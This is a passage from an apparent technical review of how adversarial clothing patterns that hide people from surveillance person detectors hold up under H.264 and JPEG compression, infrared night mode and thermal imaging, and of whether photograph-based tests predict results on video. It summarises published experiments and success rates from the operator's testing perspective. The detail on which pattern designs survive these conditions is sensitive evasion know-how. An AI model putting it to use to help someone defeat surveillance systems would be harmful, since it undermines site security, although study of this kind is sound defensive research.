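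The encoder next divides each channel into small blocks, often 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes and checks, and stores one number for the strength of each wave. It then quantises these numbers by dividing each one by a step size and rounding the result, so any wave weaker than about half a step becomes zero.

In H.264, a video format that many surveillance systems use, a quality setting such as the constant rate factor (CRF) controls this. Each increase of 6 in CRF roughly doubles the step, which is about 8 at CRF 22, 45 at CRF 37 and 144 at CRF 47. For stripes that fill an 8 × 8 block, the smallest difference between light and dark that survives simple rounding is the step divided by 5.7. That is about 1 brightness level at CRF 22, 8 at CRF 37 and 25 at CRF 47.

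In its basic form, H.264 uses the same step for fine and coarse waves, so it removes fine texture first only because the lens and sensor have already weakened it. Stripe pairs 1 cm wide keep about 4% of their contrast at 10 m. If the print spans 190 levels, that leaves roughly 8 levels, which CRF 37 would erase. A large blotch that differs from its surroundings by 50 levels would survive even CRF 47, though with rougher edges. JPEG, the common format for photographs, normally uses larger steps for finer waves, so it removes more fine texture for the same amount of compression.

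Video encoders also save data by predicting one frame from another. For each block, the encoder finds a similar area in a frame it has already coded, then stores the shift between the two and a correction for any remaining difference. Cloth that folds while the arms swing across it is harder to predict than a flat board moving steadily sideways, so it needs larger corrections. If heavy quantisation rounds those corrections to zero, the picture keeps an outdated or smeared version of the print until a later correction or a complete new frame replaces it. The pattern may therefore survive better in some frames than in others, which a test on photographs cannot show.

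### What compression does to ordinary detection

Compression would help an operator if it destroyed adversarial patterns at a level where people remain easy to detect. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, measured the second part of this, how well detection holds up under compression. They encoded 50 surveillance videos, filmed by day and night, indoors and outdoors, at five CRF levels. They then ran a YOLOv5 model on 5,790 labelled frames to detect people, bikes and vehicles. The model's F1 score combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that were correct. The last column repeats the calculation about stripes.

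| CRF | Average bit rate | F1 score | Faintest stripes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 Mb/s | 0.89 | 1 level |
| 32 | 0.63 Mb/s | 0.90 | 4 levels |
| 37 | 0.34 Mb/s | 0.89 | 8 levels |
| 42 | 0.19 Mb/s | 0.84 | 14 levels |
| 47 | 0.12 Mb/s | 0.76 | 25 levels |

Raising the CRF from 22 to 37 cut the data to about a seventh and hardly affected detection. The detection score was even slightly higher at CRF 32, possibly because compression removed noise. Beyond CRF 37 the score dropped, though results varied widely between scenes. Detection fell most for small, low-contrast and fast-moving objects, and in dark or unevenly lit scenes. It fell more for bikes than for vehicles, perhaps because compression easily breaks up a bike's thin frame.

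Size clearly affected whether the detector found people. After the software had shrunk each picture to fit a 544-pixel square, nine tenths of the people missed at CRF 22 had boxes with diagonals under 112 pixels. At CRF 47, nine tenths of those missed had diagonals under 166 pixels. On the example camera, a person would be that size at about 4.3 m and 2.9 m respectively. The detector still found many smaller people at CRF 47, but it had begun to miss larger ones too.

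None of the people in these videos wore an adversarial pattern, but the study suggests where one might fail. Between CRF 22 and 37, the encoder discards a lot of faint texture but detection stays the same, so a pattern that depends on such texture could lose its effect there. At CRF 47, the detector misses many people regardless of what they wear, so any test of a pattern would need a careful baseline. The study's original model also could not reliably detect objects overlaid with a timestamp or other text.

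Training the detector further on 22,571 artificially compressed images raised its F1 score by only about 1% at CRF 47 and did little to help it detect people whose outlines the encoder had already destroyed.

### Patches under JPEG compression

JPEG includes colour subsampling and quantisation but no prediction between frames, so tests with it cover only part of what a video encoder does. Wei and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence against the three versions of their patch. The first two numeric columns show the detector's average precision in the digital test, where a higher number means a weaker patch. The last two show the success rate in the photographs.

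| Version of the patch | Precision without JPEG | Precision with JPEG | Success without JPEG | Success with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without an ISP | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| Random ISP settings | 45.5% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Hostile ISP settings | 37.7% | 36.8% | 95.8% | 93.3% |

In the photographs, compression made the two weaker versions much more successful. For each of them, 25 of the 120 images changed from a detection to a miss. General damage to the pictures is an unlikely cause, because the digital results barely changed and average precision for people without a patch fell only from 85.0% to 84.7%. Many of the wearers may have had scores just above the threshold, where a slight change would turn a detection into a miss. Since the group took five similar images per device in each session, each set of 25 could come from as few as five combinations of device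 and session. The main text does not give the JPEG quality setting. The result supports the group's conclusion that JPEG is no defence against these patches, but it is weak evidence that compression helps patterns in general.

Retraining the detector on patched pictures worked far better. It cut the attack's success rate in the photographs to between 0 and 10.8%, while average precision for people without a patch fell by no more than one point. Average precision for people with a patch rose to more than 91%, higher than for people without one, apparently because the retrained detector had learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person.

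In other tests, JPEG compression weakened patches moderately. *DePatch* reports that it raised YOLOv2's average precision on patched pictures from 17.8% to 27.2%. Pictures without a patch score about 100% by definition, so the patch kept most of its effect. The researchers think this is because JPEG damage resembles the random changes they had included when computing the patch.

Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, tested how saving a patch as a JPEG file affects its success on people of different sizes. They computed the patch against YOLOv3 with the Leuven method and pasted it into test pictures. Saving it as a JPEG first lowered its success rate from 91.2% to 83.6% overall, and from 83.0% to 71.1% for people shorter than 30% of the picture's height. On the example camera, everyone more than about 5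 m away is that small. The detector missed 20.7% of these smaller people even without a patch. Excluding them, the success rate fell from about 79% to 64%. With the same correction, the rate for the largest people fell from 96% to 91%.

This test compressed only the patch, at its full size of 950 × 950 pixels, before the software shrank it. On a small person the patch is a few dozen pixels wide, so each of its pixels covers an area larger than a JPEG block. Good shrinking would remove most of the detail that JPEG removes, even without compression. Simple interpolation samples only a few of the original pixels and skips the rest, so the drop may depend partly on the shrinking method. In surveillance video, the encoder compresses the whole frame when the patch is already small, and a single block can then cover a large part of the patch.

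Lei and colleagues' remedy was to guide the early stages of the calculation towards low spatial frequencies, which give the patch coarser shapes. Without JPEG, this raised success on people who appeared small from 83.0% to 87.2% and left the result for those who appeared large almost unchanged. Doing this throughout the calculation lowered success, apparently because it suppressed too much detail.

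### Patches in compressed video

There appears to be no published test that encodes the same footage of a printed patch at several settings of H.264 or its successor, H.265. Many filmed tests probably include some video compression. For *Area is all you need* (2023), for example, researchers filmed a person in patterned T-shirts with a Google Pixel 7 phone and extracted about 200 frames per shirt. Phones normally compress video as they record it, but at a much higher bit rate than a surveillance stream. The study did not vary the compression.

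The closest experiment used deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a face. In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), researchers added perturbations to make detection software classify such videos as real, then saved the videos in H.264 at several compression levels. At a setting of 40, which they describe as very high compression, the perturbations still fooled one detector in 80.4% of cases and another in 90.5%. In tests without access to the detector's internals, optimising the perturbations across random alterations of the video clearly improved success against the first detector on compressed video.

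Those researchers wrote their perturbations directly into the video's pixels, with no print, lens or changing distance to weaken them. A printed patch on a distant person is much weaker by the time it reaches the encoder, and folds make it harder to predict from frame to frame. But the perturbations survived at a setting between CRF 37, where detection in the surveillance videos was still intact, and CRF 42, where it had begun to fail. If strong printed blotches survive equally well, an operator could not remove them with heavier compression without also causing the detector to miss some people.

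## Measurements and tests in infrared night mode

The processing and compression tests all started from colour pictures. After dark, many surveillance cameras switch to a night mode that records near-infrared light as a grey picture. A printed pattern appears in that picture only if its inks reflect different amounts of near-infrared light. A designer who computes a pattern from daylight photographs doesn't take this into account.

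### How the camera switches

Silicon image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which begins just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, at about 700 nanometres (nm). During the day, an infrared-blocking filter keeps this light from distorting the colours. When the scene gets dark enough, a small electromagnet slides the filter aside. According to Axis' *IR in surveillance* (2026), the camera then records both visible and near-infrared light, which makes it more sensitive.

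Moonlight and incandescent bulbs supply some near-infrared light, but in complete darkness the camera needs infrared lamps. These normally emit at about 850 nm and may have a faint red glow. Lamps at 940 nm are harder to notice, but sensors are slightly less sensitive to that wavelength.

Many cameras have infrared lamps built in around the lens. The light reaching a person falls with the square of the distance, so someone 20 m away receives a sixteenth as much as someone 5 m away. Automatic exposure cannot suit both people, and the nearer one may appear as a white shape without detail. Axis sells cameras that adjust the strength and angle of their lamps to prevent this.

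A lens also focuses infrared at a slightly different distance than visible light. Unless the lens corrects for this, switching to night mode softens the picture and removes some of a print's fine texture.

The operator can influence when the camera switches to night mode. The manual for one Axis camera describes a setting that keeps the infrared-cut filter in place, which preserves colour but makes the camera less sensitive to light, and another that changes the light level at which the camera switches. Two identical cameras with different settings could therefore record the same shirt on the same evening, one in colour and the other in grey.

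### Why colour and printed texture fade

The value that a sensor records for a patch of cloth in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) is

$$I_c = \int L(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $L$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ is the share of it that the cloth reflects, and $S_c$ is the channel's sensitivity. In daylight the three sensitivities differ greatly, so a red cloth and a blue one give different sets of three numbers.

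*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) plots these sensitivities for three colour cameras. In the near-infrared, the red, green and blue curves almost coincide, so every surface gives three nearly equal values and looks grey. *Visibility Constrained Wide-band Illumination Spectrum Design for Seeing-in-the-Dark* (2023) reports the same overlap at 940 nm. A lamp that emits a single wavelength would remove the colours even if the curves differed. Each channel would record the same reflectance multiplied by its own constant, so the whole picture would have one tint, as it does under a sodium street lamp.

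Printed texture fades in infrared because many dyes absorb visible light but let near-infrared through to the fibres underneath, which reflect it. Niu and colleagues photographed clothes with the same colour camera through three filters: the usual one that blocks infrared, one that passes everything above 700 nm, and one that passes only a narrow band around 850 nm. The fabric texture was weaker with the second filter and weakest with the third. The group also took 50 reflectance curves from each of two scenes. The curves varied widely in visible light but were similar around 850 nm. In a public dataset of people filmed in infrared, they found clothing that looked uniformly white.

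This evidence consists of example pictures and curves, with no figure for how much contrast a typical print loses, and none of the fabrics carried an adversarial pattern. There are also exceptions. *IR in surveillance* mentions that a dark jacket can look much lighter in night mode, and that the reverse can happen. *Attention-Guided NIR Image Colorization via Adaptive Fusion of Semantic and Texture Clues* (2021) shows examples of objects with similar colours in daylight but very different brightness in near-infrared. A print's colours are therefore a poor guide to how it will look at 850 nm.

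### Two inks at dusk and in the dark

Suppose a pattern is printed in yellow and navy ink. The yellow ink reflects 90% of red light, 80% of green and 10% of blue, while the navy ink reflects 4%, 6% and 20%. At 850 nm, both reflect 70%.

With the same gamma curve as in the exposure table, a daylight photograph records the yellow as 243, 230 and 90 in red, green and blue, and the navy as 59, 71 and 123. Software usually converts such a photograph to greyscale by adding the three values with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which gives 218 for the yellow and 73 for the navy. A night-mode camera with only 850 nm lamps records 217 for both.

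A greyscale copy of a daylight photograph is a poor substitute for a night-mode picture. In this example, the copy keeps a contrast of 145 levels that the night camera does not record. It also shows the wearer's dark jacket as dark, when the night camera might show it as pale.

The camera still records visible light in night mode, so the result also depends on nearby lighting. The table shows the two inks under different mixtures of visible and infrared light, assuming that the sensor weights red, green and blue light equally. The first column is the share of the signal from white paper that comes from visible light.

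| Visible share | Yellow ink | Navy ink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 202 | 90 | 112 |
| 50% | 210 | 168 | 42 |
| 10% | 215 | 208 | 7 |
| 0% | 217 | 217 | 0 |

With the camera in night mode, a good part of the pattern could remain visible under a street lamp but be almost gone a few metres further into the dark. At a visible share of 10%, the remaining difference is about what simple rounding in a video encoder discards at CRF 37.

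Software can add colours to a near-infrared picture, but it has to guess them. *Histogram Assisted Quality Aware Generative Model for Resolution Invariant NIR Image Colorization* (2026) lists unnatural and inconsistent hues among the problems of current methods. When two inks match in infrared, the software has no information in the picture from which to find the boundary between them. *Infrared* (2021), a guide from Amped Software, which makes software for examining video evidence, advises against drawing any conclusion about colour from infrared footage.

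There appears to be no published test of a daylight pattern worn in front of a surveillance camera in night mode. Measurements by Niu and colleagues make a large loss likely for many dyed fabrics lit mainly by 850 nm lamps, but nobody has shown how large it is.

### Patterns designed for near-infrared

A pattern can still work at night if it has contrast in the infrared. Niu and colleagues simulated people whose clothing had large areas that looked either bright or dark at 850 nm, and searched for arrangements that lowered the score from the detector YOLOv5. The search needed only the detector's output, not access to the network's weights. They then photographed people wearing one of these arrangements, from all sides, in various poses and at three distances.

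The table gives percentages. The success rates follow the second formula from the opening section, which compares detections with and without the pattern.

| Distance | Detection rate in ordinary clothing | Success of all-bright clothing | Success of the designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100.0 | 32.6 | 76.2 |
| 4 m | 98.8 | 33.7 | 91.2 |
| 5 m | 96.3 | 28.3 | 96.4 |
| Average | 98.4 | 31.5 | 87.9 |

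All-bright clothing is a useful comparison because it looks unusual at night, but its design involves no search for an arrangement. It accounts for part of the effect, but the designed pattern's average success is still about 82% when all-bright clothing is the baseline.

The pattern worked more often at greater distances, whereas most daylight patterns became weaker as people moved back. Niu and colleagues suggest that it did worse close to the lamps because the dark areas no longer looked fully black and the head, hands and feet were easier to see. They infer that the pattern is relevant to real installations, where cameras are usually farther away. The shapes are coarse enough to remain visible at some distance, since an area 30 cm wide would cover about 14 pixels at 20 m in the example camera's image. But the detector's average confidence in people without a pattern also fell, from 0.89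 at 3 m to 0.72 at 5 m, so results at 20 m would need their own baseline.

The success rate was also higher in the photographs than in the simulation, where the best arrangement reached 56% against the same detector. Automatic exposure may have contributed to the difference. Niu and colleagues explain that very bright areas can make the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture, possibly including the wearer's face and hands. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the simulation also covered many more poses and people.

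The test used one detector family, YOLOv5, and one laboratory camera with 850 nm lamps beside the lens. Its longest distance was 5 m, shorter than the range of many outdoor cameras. The paper does not report how many photographs each percentage represents. The test shows that night mode does not protect a detector from every pattern, but its results do not reliably predict how often a pattern would work at an actual site.

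### Moving the lamps away from the lens

The bright areas in this design send light back towards its source. Because the lamps surround the lens, much of that light enters the camera. Niu and colleagues point out that these areas would no longer look bright if the lamps were somewhere else, but they didn't test this. They also mention that separate lamps take up more space and may be blocked by objects.

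The benefit would probably depend on distance. If a lamp is 2 m to the side of the camera, its light reaches a person at 5 m at an angle of about 22° to the camera's line of sight. At 20 m the angle is less than 6°, so more of the returning light might reach the lens. The dark areas do not depend on the lamp's position in the same way and would remain.

Separate infrared lamps are already common, and Axis recommends them for longer range. They also draw insects and dirt away from the lens. But some installations use both separate and built-in lamps, and when the built-in lamps are on, their light can still return to the lens.

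### A detector trained on too few kinds of clothing

Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of YOLOv5, training it further on 13,000 near-infrared frames of 13 people, half showing them from the front and half from behind. An operator might do the same to improve detection at night. In the simulation, though, the fine-tuned version was much easier to fool. The table shows success rates in percent.

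| Simulated clothing | Standard YOLOv5 | Fine-tuned YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| All dark | 0.7 | 75.9 |
| All bright | 23.2 | 58.4 |
| Random bright and dark areas | 12.9 | 79.8 |
| Best designed arrangement | 56.2 | 94.1 |

The standard detector, which was trained on ordinary colour photographs, found nearly all of the all-dark figures. The near-infrared pictures therefore contained enough information to detect a dark figure, but the fine-tuned detector had lost the ability to use it. This is probably because clothing tends to look pale and plain at 850 nm, so 13 people provide few examples of dark or patterned clothing. The detector could lower its training error by treating a pale, even area as a sign of a person.

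However, the fine-tuned version also missed more than half of the all-bright figures, which should have resembled its training data more closely. The simulated figures were areas of black and white without folds or shading, so the detector may have missed them partly because they didn't look like real people. Niu and colleagues did not photograph anyone to test the fine-tuned version. The 76% therefore doesn't predict how often such a detector would miss a real person in a dark coat, but it gives an operator good reason to include people who look dark in infrared when training and testing a detector.

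Niu and colleagues blame the limited variety of near-infrared pictures in general. Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* describes the opposite hypothesis, that near-infrared face recognition is more secure than the visible-light kind because its pictures vary less, and presents attacks developed to test it. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that near-infrared systems are vulnerable to physical attacks. For person detectors, the standard YOLOv5 result suggests that varied training data can partly compensate for uniform pictures. Niu and colleagues expect that adding pictures of their patterns to the training data would also help, but they didn't try it.

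### Thermal imaging is a different technology

Many studies that describe a pattern as working in "infrared" tested it with thermal cameras. A night-mode camera records near-infrared light from a lamp or another source after it bounces off the scene. A thermal camera has a different sensor, which records the heat radiation that objects emit themselves, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. An object at absolute temperature $T$, in kelvins, emits most strongly at a wavelength of about

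$$\lambda_{peak} = \frac{2898}{T} \text{ micrometres}$$

Clothing at 30 °C, or 303 kelvins, emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.6 micrometres. It emits practically nothing at 0.85 micrometres, the wavelength of an 850 nm lamp. Warming a garment by a few degrees can therefore change a thermal image without adding any detectable glow to a night-mode image.

For the same reason, printed colours don't carry over to thermal cameras. *AdvDyn* (2026), a study of patches for thermal cameras, describes methods based on visible colour as ineffective there because the sensor responds to emitted radiation rather than surface colour. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) presents clothing designed for thermal detectors, and *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* describes heated clothing for visible and thermal cameras. The results for these two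 designs should not be treated as evidence about ordinary night mode.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports the most thorough physical test of this kind. The researchers filmed five volunteers in 116 videos and took 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal pictures from them. Three detectors that combine the two pictures missed people in the adversarial clothing 74% to 79% of the time, and people in ordinary clothing 15% to 20% of the time. Miss rates for clothing with a random pattern were within a percentage point or two of those for ordinary clothing.

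The researchers also ran YOLOv11 separately on each kind of picture. It missed the wearers in 61% of visible pictures and 64% of thermal ones. Measured against ordinary clothing, those rates fall to about 57% and 60%. If an alarm reacts to either picture, a wearer avoids it only when the detector misses them in both. That would happen about 39% of the time if the two kinds of miss were unrelated, but they probably coincide more often.

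This is substantial evidence that using a thermal camera alongside an ordinary one doesn't rule out evasion, but it reveals very little about cameras with infrared lamps. The visible pictures came from an iPhone, some of them at nightfall, and the researchers did not measure the clothing at 850 nm. In night mode, the printed part of the design could fade, and the part intended for the thermal camera could look bright, dark or the same as the cloth around it. Dela Cruz and colleagues caution that a result from colour pictures alone may reveal little about night systems that combine visible and thermal cameras. The same caution applies to using thermal results to predict near-infrared ones.

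### Cameras that keep colour at night

Some cameras delay the switch to infrared. They combine a sensitive sensor, a lens that gathers a lot of light and strong noise reduction to produce colour pictures in very dim scenes. Axis sells this as Lightfinder. Below a certain light level, too few visible photons reach the sensor during each frame, and the camera has to use near-infrared. An operator can also light the scene with white lamps. These may deter intruders, but they disturb neighbours and drivers, and some places restrict them.

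Colour footage helps a guard describe what someone was wearing, but it also shows the differences between the inks in a daylight pattern. A site that replaces infrared lamps with white ones, or keeps the infrared-blocking filter in place, may therefore lose whatever protection night mode provides against such prints.

The pattern would still look worse than by day. Axis explains in a camera's user guide that colour pictures become less bright and clear as visible light fades. As in any dim scene, noise, heavier filtering and longer motion smears also remove fine texture. Large, strongly coloured shapes might survive. Patterns computed for long range already rely on these shapes, but no one appears to have published a test of such patterns with a colour night camera.

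## Whether tests on photographs predict results on surveillance video

Most success rates for adversarial patterns come from still pictures. An operator needs to know whether the system detects a person at any point during a visit lasting seconds or minutes. Photographs can be misleading because they may show conditions that the camera rarely records. The success rate per picture is also a poor predictor of the result for a whole visit, since a detector that misses someone in most frames may still find them in a few.

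### How a pattern comes to fit its test

Designers usually compute a patch by pasting it onto people in photographs, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes. If those people are large, upright and well lit, as in the Leuven group's pictures, the computation does not penalize a pattern that fails on a small figure in shadow.

Pasting a patch into a photograph also gives the detector a patch that no camera has recorded. Its edges are sharp, its colours are exact and it sits in the same place on every body. The designer usually also knows the detector. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* assumes complete knowledge of one model while computing the patch, although it expects the patch to work on unknown models too.

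Researchers normally test a patch on pictures they did not use to create it, which shows whether it works on new people. But if the test and training pictures come from the same collection, and the same software pastes the patch onto both, they have the same lighting, framing and sharpness. A high success rate then cannot show how much the patch depends on those conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues note that outside the photograph collection, printing loses fine detail, the body bends, the wearer moves, and several cameras with different settings may record the same person. More cameras alone make hiding much harder. If a pattern has a 75% chance of hiding someone from each of three cameras, and the results are independent, it has a 42% chance of hiding them from all three.

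### Benchmarks that use real scenes

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how much simple pasting inflates success. They took street photographs containing 14,651 road signs and worked out, for each sign, how the viewpoint had distorted its shape and how the light had changed its colours. Their software applies the same changes to any digital patch before placing it on the sign. The lighting step is

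$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $P$ is the original patch, $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The software estimates both numbers from the sign in the photograph. To check the method, the group photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the prints with the simulated versions.

For the simpler test, the group pasted a drawn sign at a random place on a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15°. The table gives success rates in percent for a simplified version of the benchmark with 11 kinds of sign, excluding signs that the detector missed without a patch. The small patch is 25 cm square, and the large one is two 25 × 51 cm pieces.

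| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, photographed signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, photographed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

The small patch succeeded about twice as often in the simpler test, but the large patch's success rate was only 13 to 18 points higher. A patch that covers much of its target seems strong enough to keep working under harder conditions. The two tests also ranked the individual kinds of sign differently, so the drawn signs were not a reliable guide even to which patches were better.

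The group computed separate patches for the drawn and the photographed signs, so the table does not show how the same patch performs on both the easier and the harder test. A further test, on versions of the three detectors that the group had trained to resist patches, comes closer to that comparison. Against the resistant Faster R-CNN, small patches made on drawn signs had a success rate of 44% on drawn signs and 3% on photographed signs. The rates fell from 73% to 12% for YOLOF and from 23% to 0.4% for DINO.

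Lighting mattered more than viewpoint. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN. Adding random colour changes and noise while computing the patch made no significant difference.

REAP lets researchers test any new patch on the same signs and switch off one effect at a time. However, the software adds the patch after the camera has processed the picture, so the lens, noise filter and encoder have affected the sign and the street but not the patch. REAP can therefore show how light and viewpoint affect a patch, but it leaves out most of the imaging chain.

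For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they chose. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person, rather than to hide a real one.

The next table compares the percentages of pasted and photographed patches that made the detector report the intended object. Each patch was tested on the detector it was made for. "Small" means the patch filled less than a tenth of the picture.

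| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small only | Photographed, small only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Patch size explains much of the difference between the first two columns, where printing and photographing appear to destroy most of the effect. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2%. Among small patches, the difference nearly disappears for two detectors and reverses for Faster R-CNN.

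The photographed patches were still weaker than the pasted ones by a looser measure, which counts any false object detected on the patch. For small patches, the rate fell from 80% when pasted to 41% when photographed with Faster R-CNN, from 53% to 14% with SSD and from 61% to 27% with RetinaNet. The sizes still don't quite match in this comparison, because the small pasted patches filled at least 5% of the picture.

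A patch that fills 2% of the frame is large for surveillance video. A 40 cm patch would have to be about 1.9 m from the example camera to fill that much of its picture. APRICOT also has few steep views, with only 15 photographs that annotators judged to show a patch turned by more than 45°. Each photograph combines one distance, one angle and one kind of light, so researchers cannot change a single condition and repeat the picture. They also cannot test a new patch without printing it and going out to photograph it.

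### Mapping the views from which a patch works

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine the realism of photographs with the control of a simulation. They photograph a real scene from many sides, then use Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model from small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which can produce pictures from new viewpoints. An existing method computes a patch from one photograph, called the anchor view, and the software attaches the patch to the object's surface in the model. The patch stays fixed while a virtual camera moves around it.

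The result is a map of the views from which the patch works, which Yuan and Zhang call its operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the patch succeeds in that view and 0 if it fails.

To check the method, the researchers built models of seven scenes, each containing one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They also attached printed patches to the real objects and took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and produced a matching picture from the model. As a simpler alternative, they warped the flat patch to fit the viewpoint and pasted it into a picture of the scene without the patch. The table gives success rates in percent.

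| Distance | Angle from the front | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
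| All views | | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement by subtracting the difference between two success rates from 100%. Over all views, agreement with the photographs is 99.3% for AdvScene and 93.5% for pasting. Despite its high overall agreement, pasting predicted 60% success in close, oblique views where the real patch almost never worked.

The average hides this error because pasting overestimated the rate in two rows and underestimated it in the other six, so the errors largely cancelled. The average size of the error, ignoring direction and weighting each row equally, was 19 points for pasting and 6 for AdvScene. Predicting 45% for every view without looking at a picture would also score nearly perfect agreement on the overall measure. The measure also does not show whether the real and simulated patches succeeded in the same pictures.

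The individual rows also need caution. At angles over 45°, the real patches succeeded in 0.2% of photographs taken from under 1 m but in 67% of those taken from 1 to 3 m. The greater distance alone is unlikely to cause such a large increase. With only seven objects, the two rows may consist mostly of photographs of different objects.

Beyond 3 m, where most surveillance takes place, AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They therefore rely mainly on near and medium distances when interpreting their larger simulations. Pasting underestimated success beyond 3 m, so an operator cannot assume that a pasted test always gives an upper limit.

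The larger simulations used 59 scenes with a central object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, and produced 2,457 views of each scene. Attack success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera turned, moved around the object or changed its distance. The fall was lopsided in the driving scenes because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also had different weak regions for the same views, so matching results in one photograph would not show that they are equally vulnerable.

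Applying random changes of size, rotation and perspective while computing the patch widened the range of views in which it worked far more than applying blur, noise or compression did. It remains unclear whether modelling a camera's losses helps on surveillance video, because the simulations concentrate on geometry and leave out motion blur, changing light and sensor-specific processing. A patch prepared for those effects therefore had little chance to perform better.

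AdvScene also does not directly cover clothing, because it assumes a flat patch on a rigid object in a mostly still scene. Its comparison with real photographs used a classifier, which names what a picture shows, rather than a detector, which has to find a person. A comparable map for a garment would have to include the wearer's movements and the folds in the cloth.

### From single frames to a whole visit

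Suppose a detector misses the wearer of a pattern in 75% of frames. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance that the detector misses the person in 25 frames in a row, which is one second of ordinary video, would be

$$0.75^{25} \approx 0.00075$$

or about 1 in 1,300.

Consecutive frames in real video are correlated. At 25 frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves less than 6 cm between frames, and the pose, the light and the visible part of the print hardly change. If the result never changed during that second, the chance would be 75%. The true value normally lies between these extremes, and the success rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

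A simple model shows how much the order of the misses matters. In it, the result in each frame depends only on the result in the previous frame. Every row in the table has a success rate of 75% per frame.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Chance of one second without a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (independent frames) | 4 frames | 0.08% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 6% |
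| 95% | 20 frames | 22% |
| 99% | 100 frames | 59% |
| 100% (result never changes) | no end | 75% |

Regular movement can make the value even lower than in the first row. If a swinging arm uncovers the body's outline every half second and the detector finds the person each time, no full second passes without a detection. The detector may still miss 75% of frames or more.

To find the true chance that a wearer completes a walk undetected, researchers would need to record the detector's result for every frame of many separate walks, in order, along with the frame rate and confidence threshold. They could then count the share of walks without a detection. Photographs taken one at a time can't provide this measurement, however many there are. Many walks are needed because even if the detector finds the wearer at least once in each of 20 walks, the true chance of a walk without a detection could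 still be as high as 14%.

Correlation between frames also makes a test look larger than it is. In the model where a miss has a 95% chance of being followed by another miss, 250 frames from a ten-second clip give about as much information about the success rate as 28 independent frames.

The result can also depend on the alarm's rules. Many false alarms last only a frame or two, so an operator may set the system to require three detections in a row. If frames are independent and the miss rate is 75%, an alarm that needs only one detection would almost certainly sound within one second. An alarm that needs three in a row would have about a 25% chance of sounding within one second and about a 95% chance within ten. If detections come in clusters, three in a row become more likely at the same miss rate.

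Some designers, including the AdvSerial team, already work with sequences of frames. Zhou and colleagues weight each frame by when it occurs in a walking sequence. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that a miss in one frame may matter little if the tracker recovers the person's identity afterwards. They arrange tests in five stages: digital tests, printed patterns at short range, changes of distance and camera, persistence over time, and systems that combine visible and thermal cameras. They write that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five.

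### Street footage without adversarial patterns

A detector's confidence depends on where a person stands, even without an adversarial pattern. *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), the summary of a talk at the security conference DEF CON, describes this for five detectors and footage from three streets. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed measurements from what appears to be the same work.

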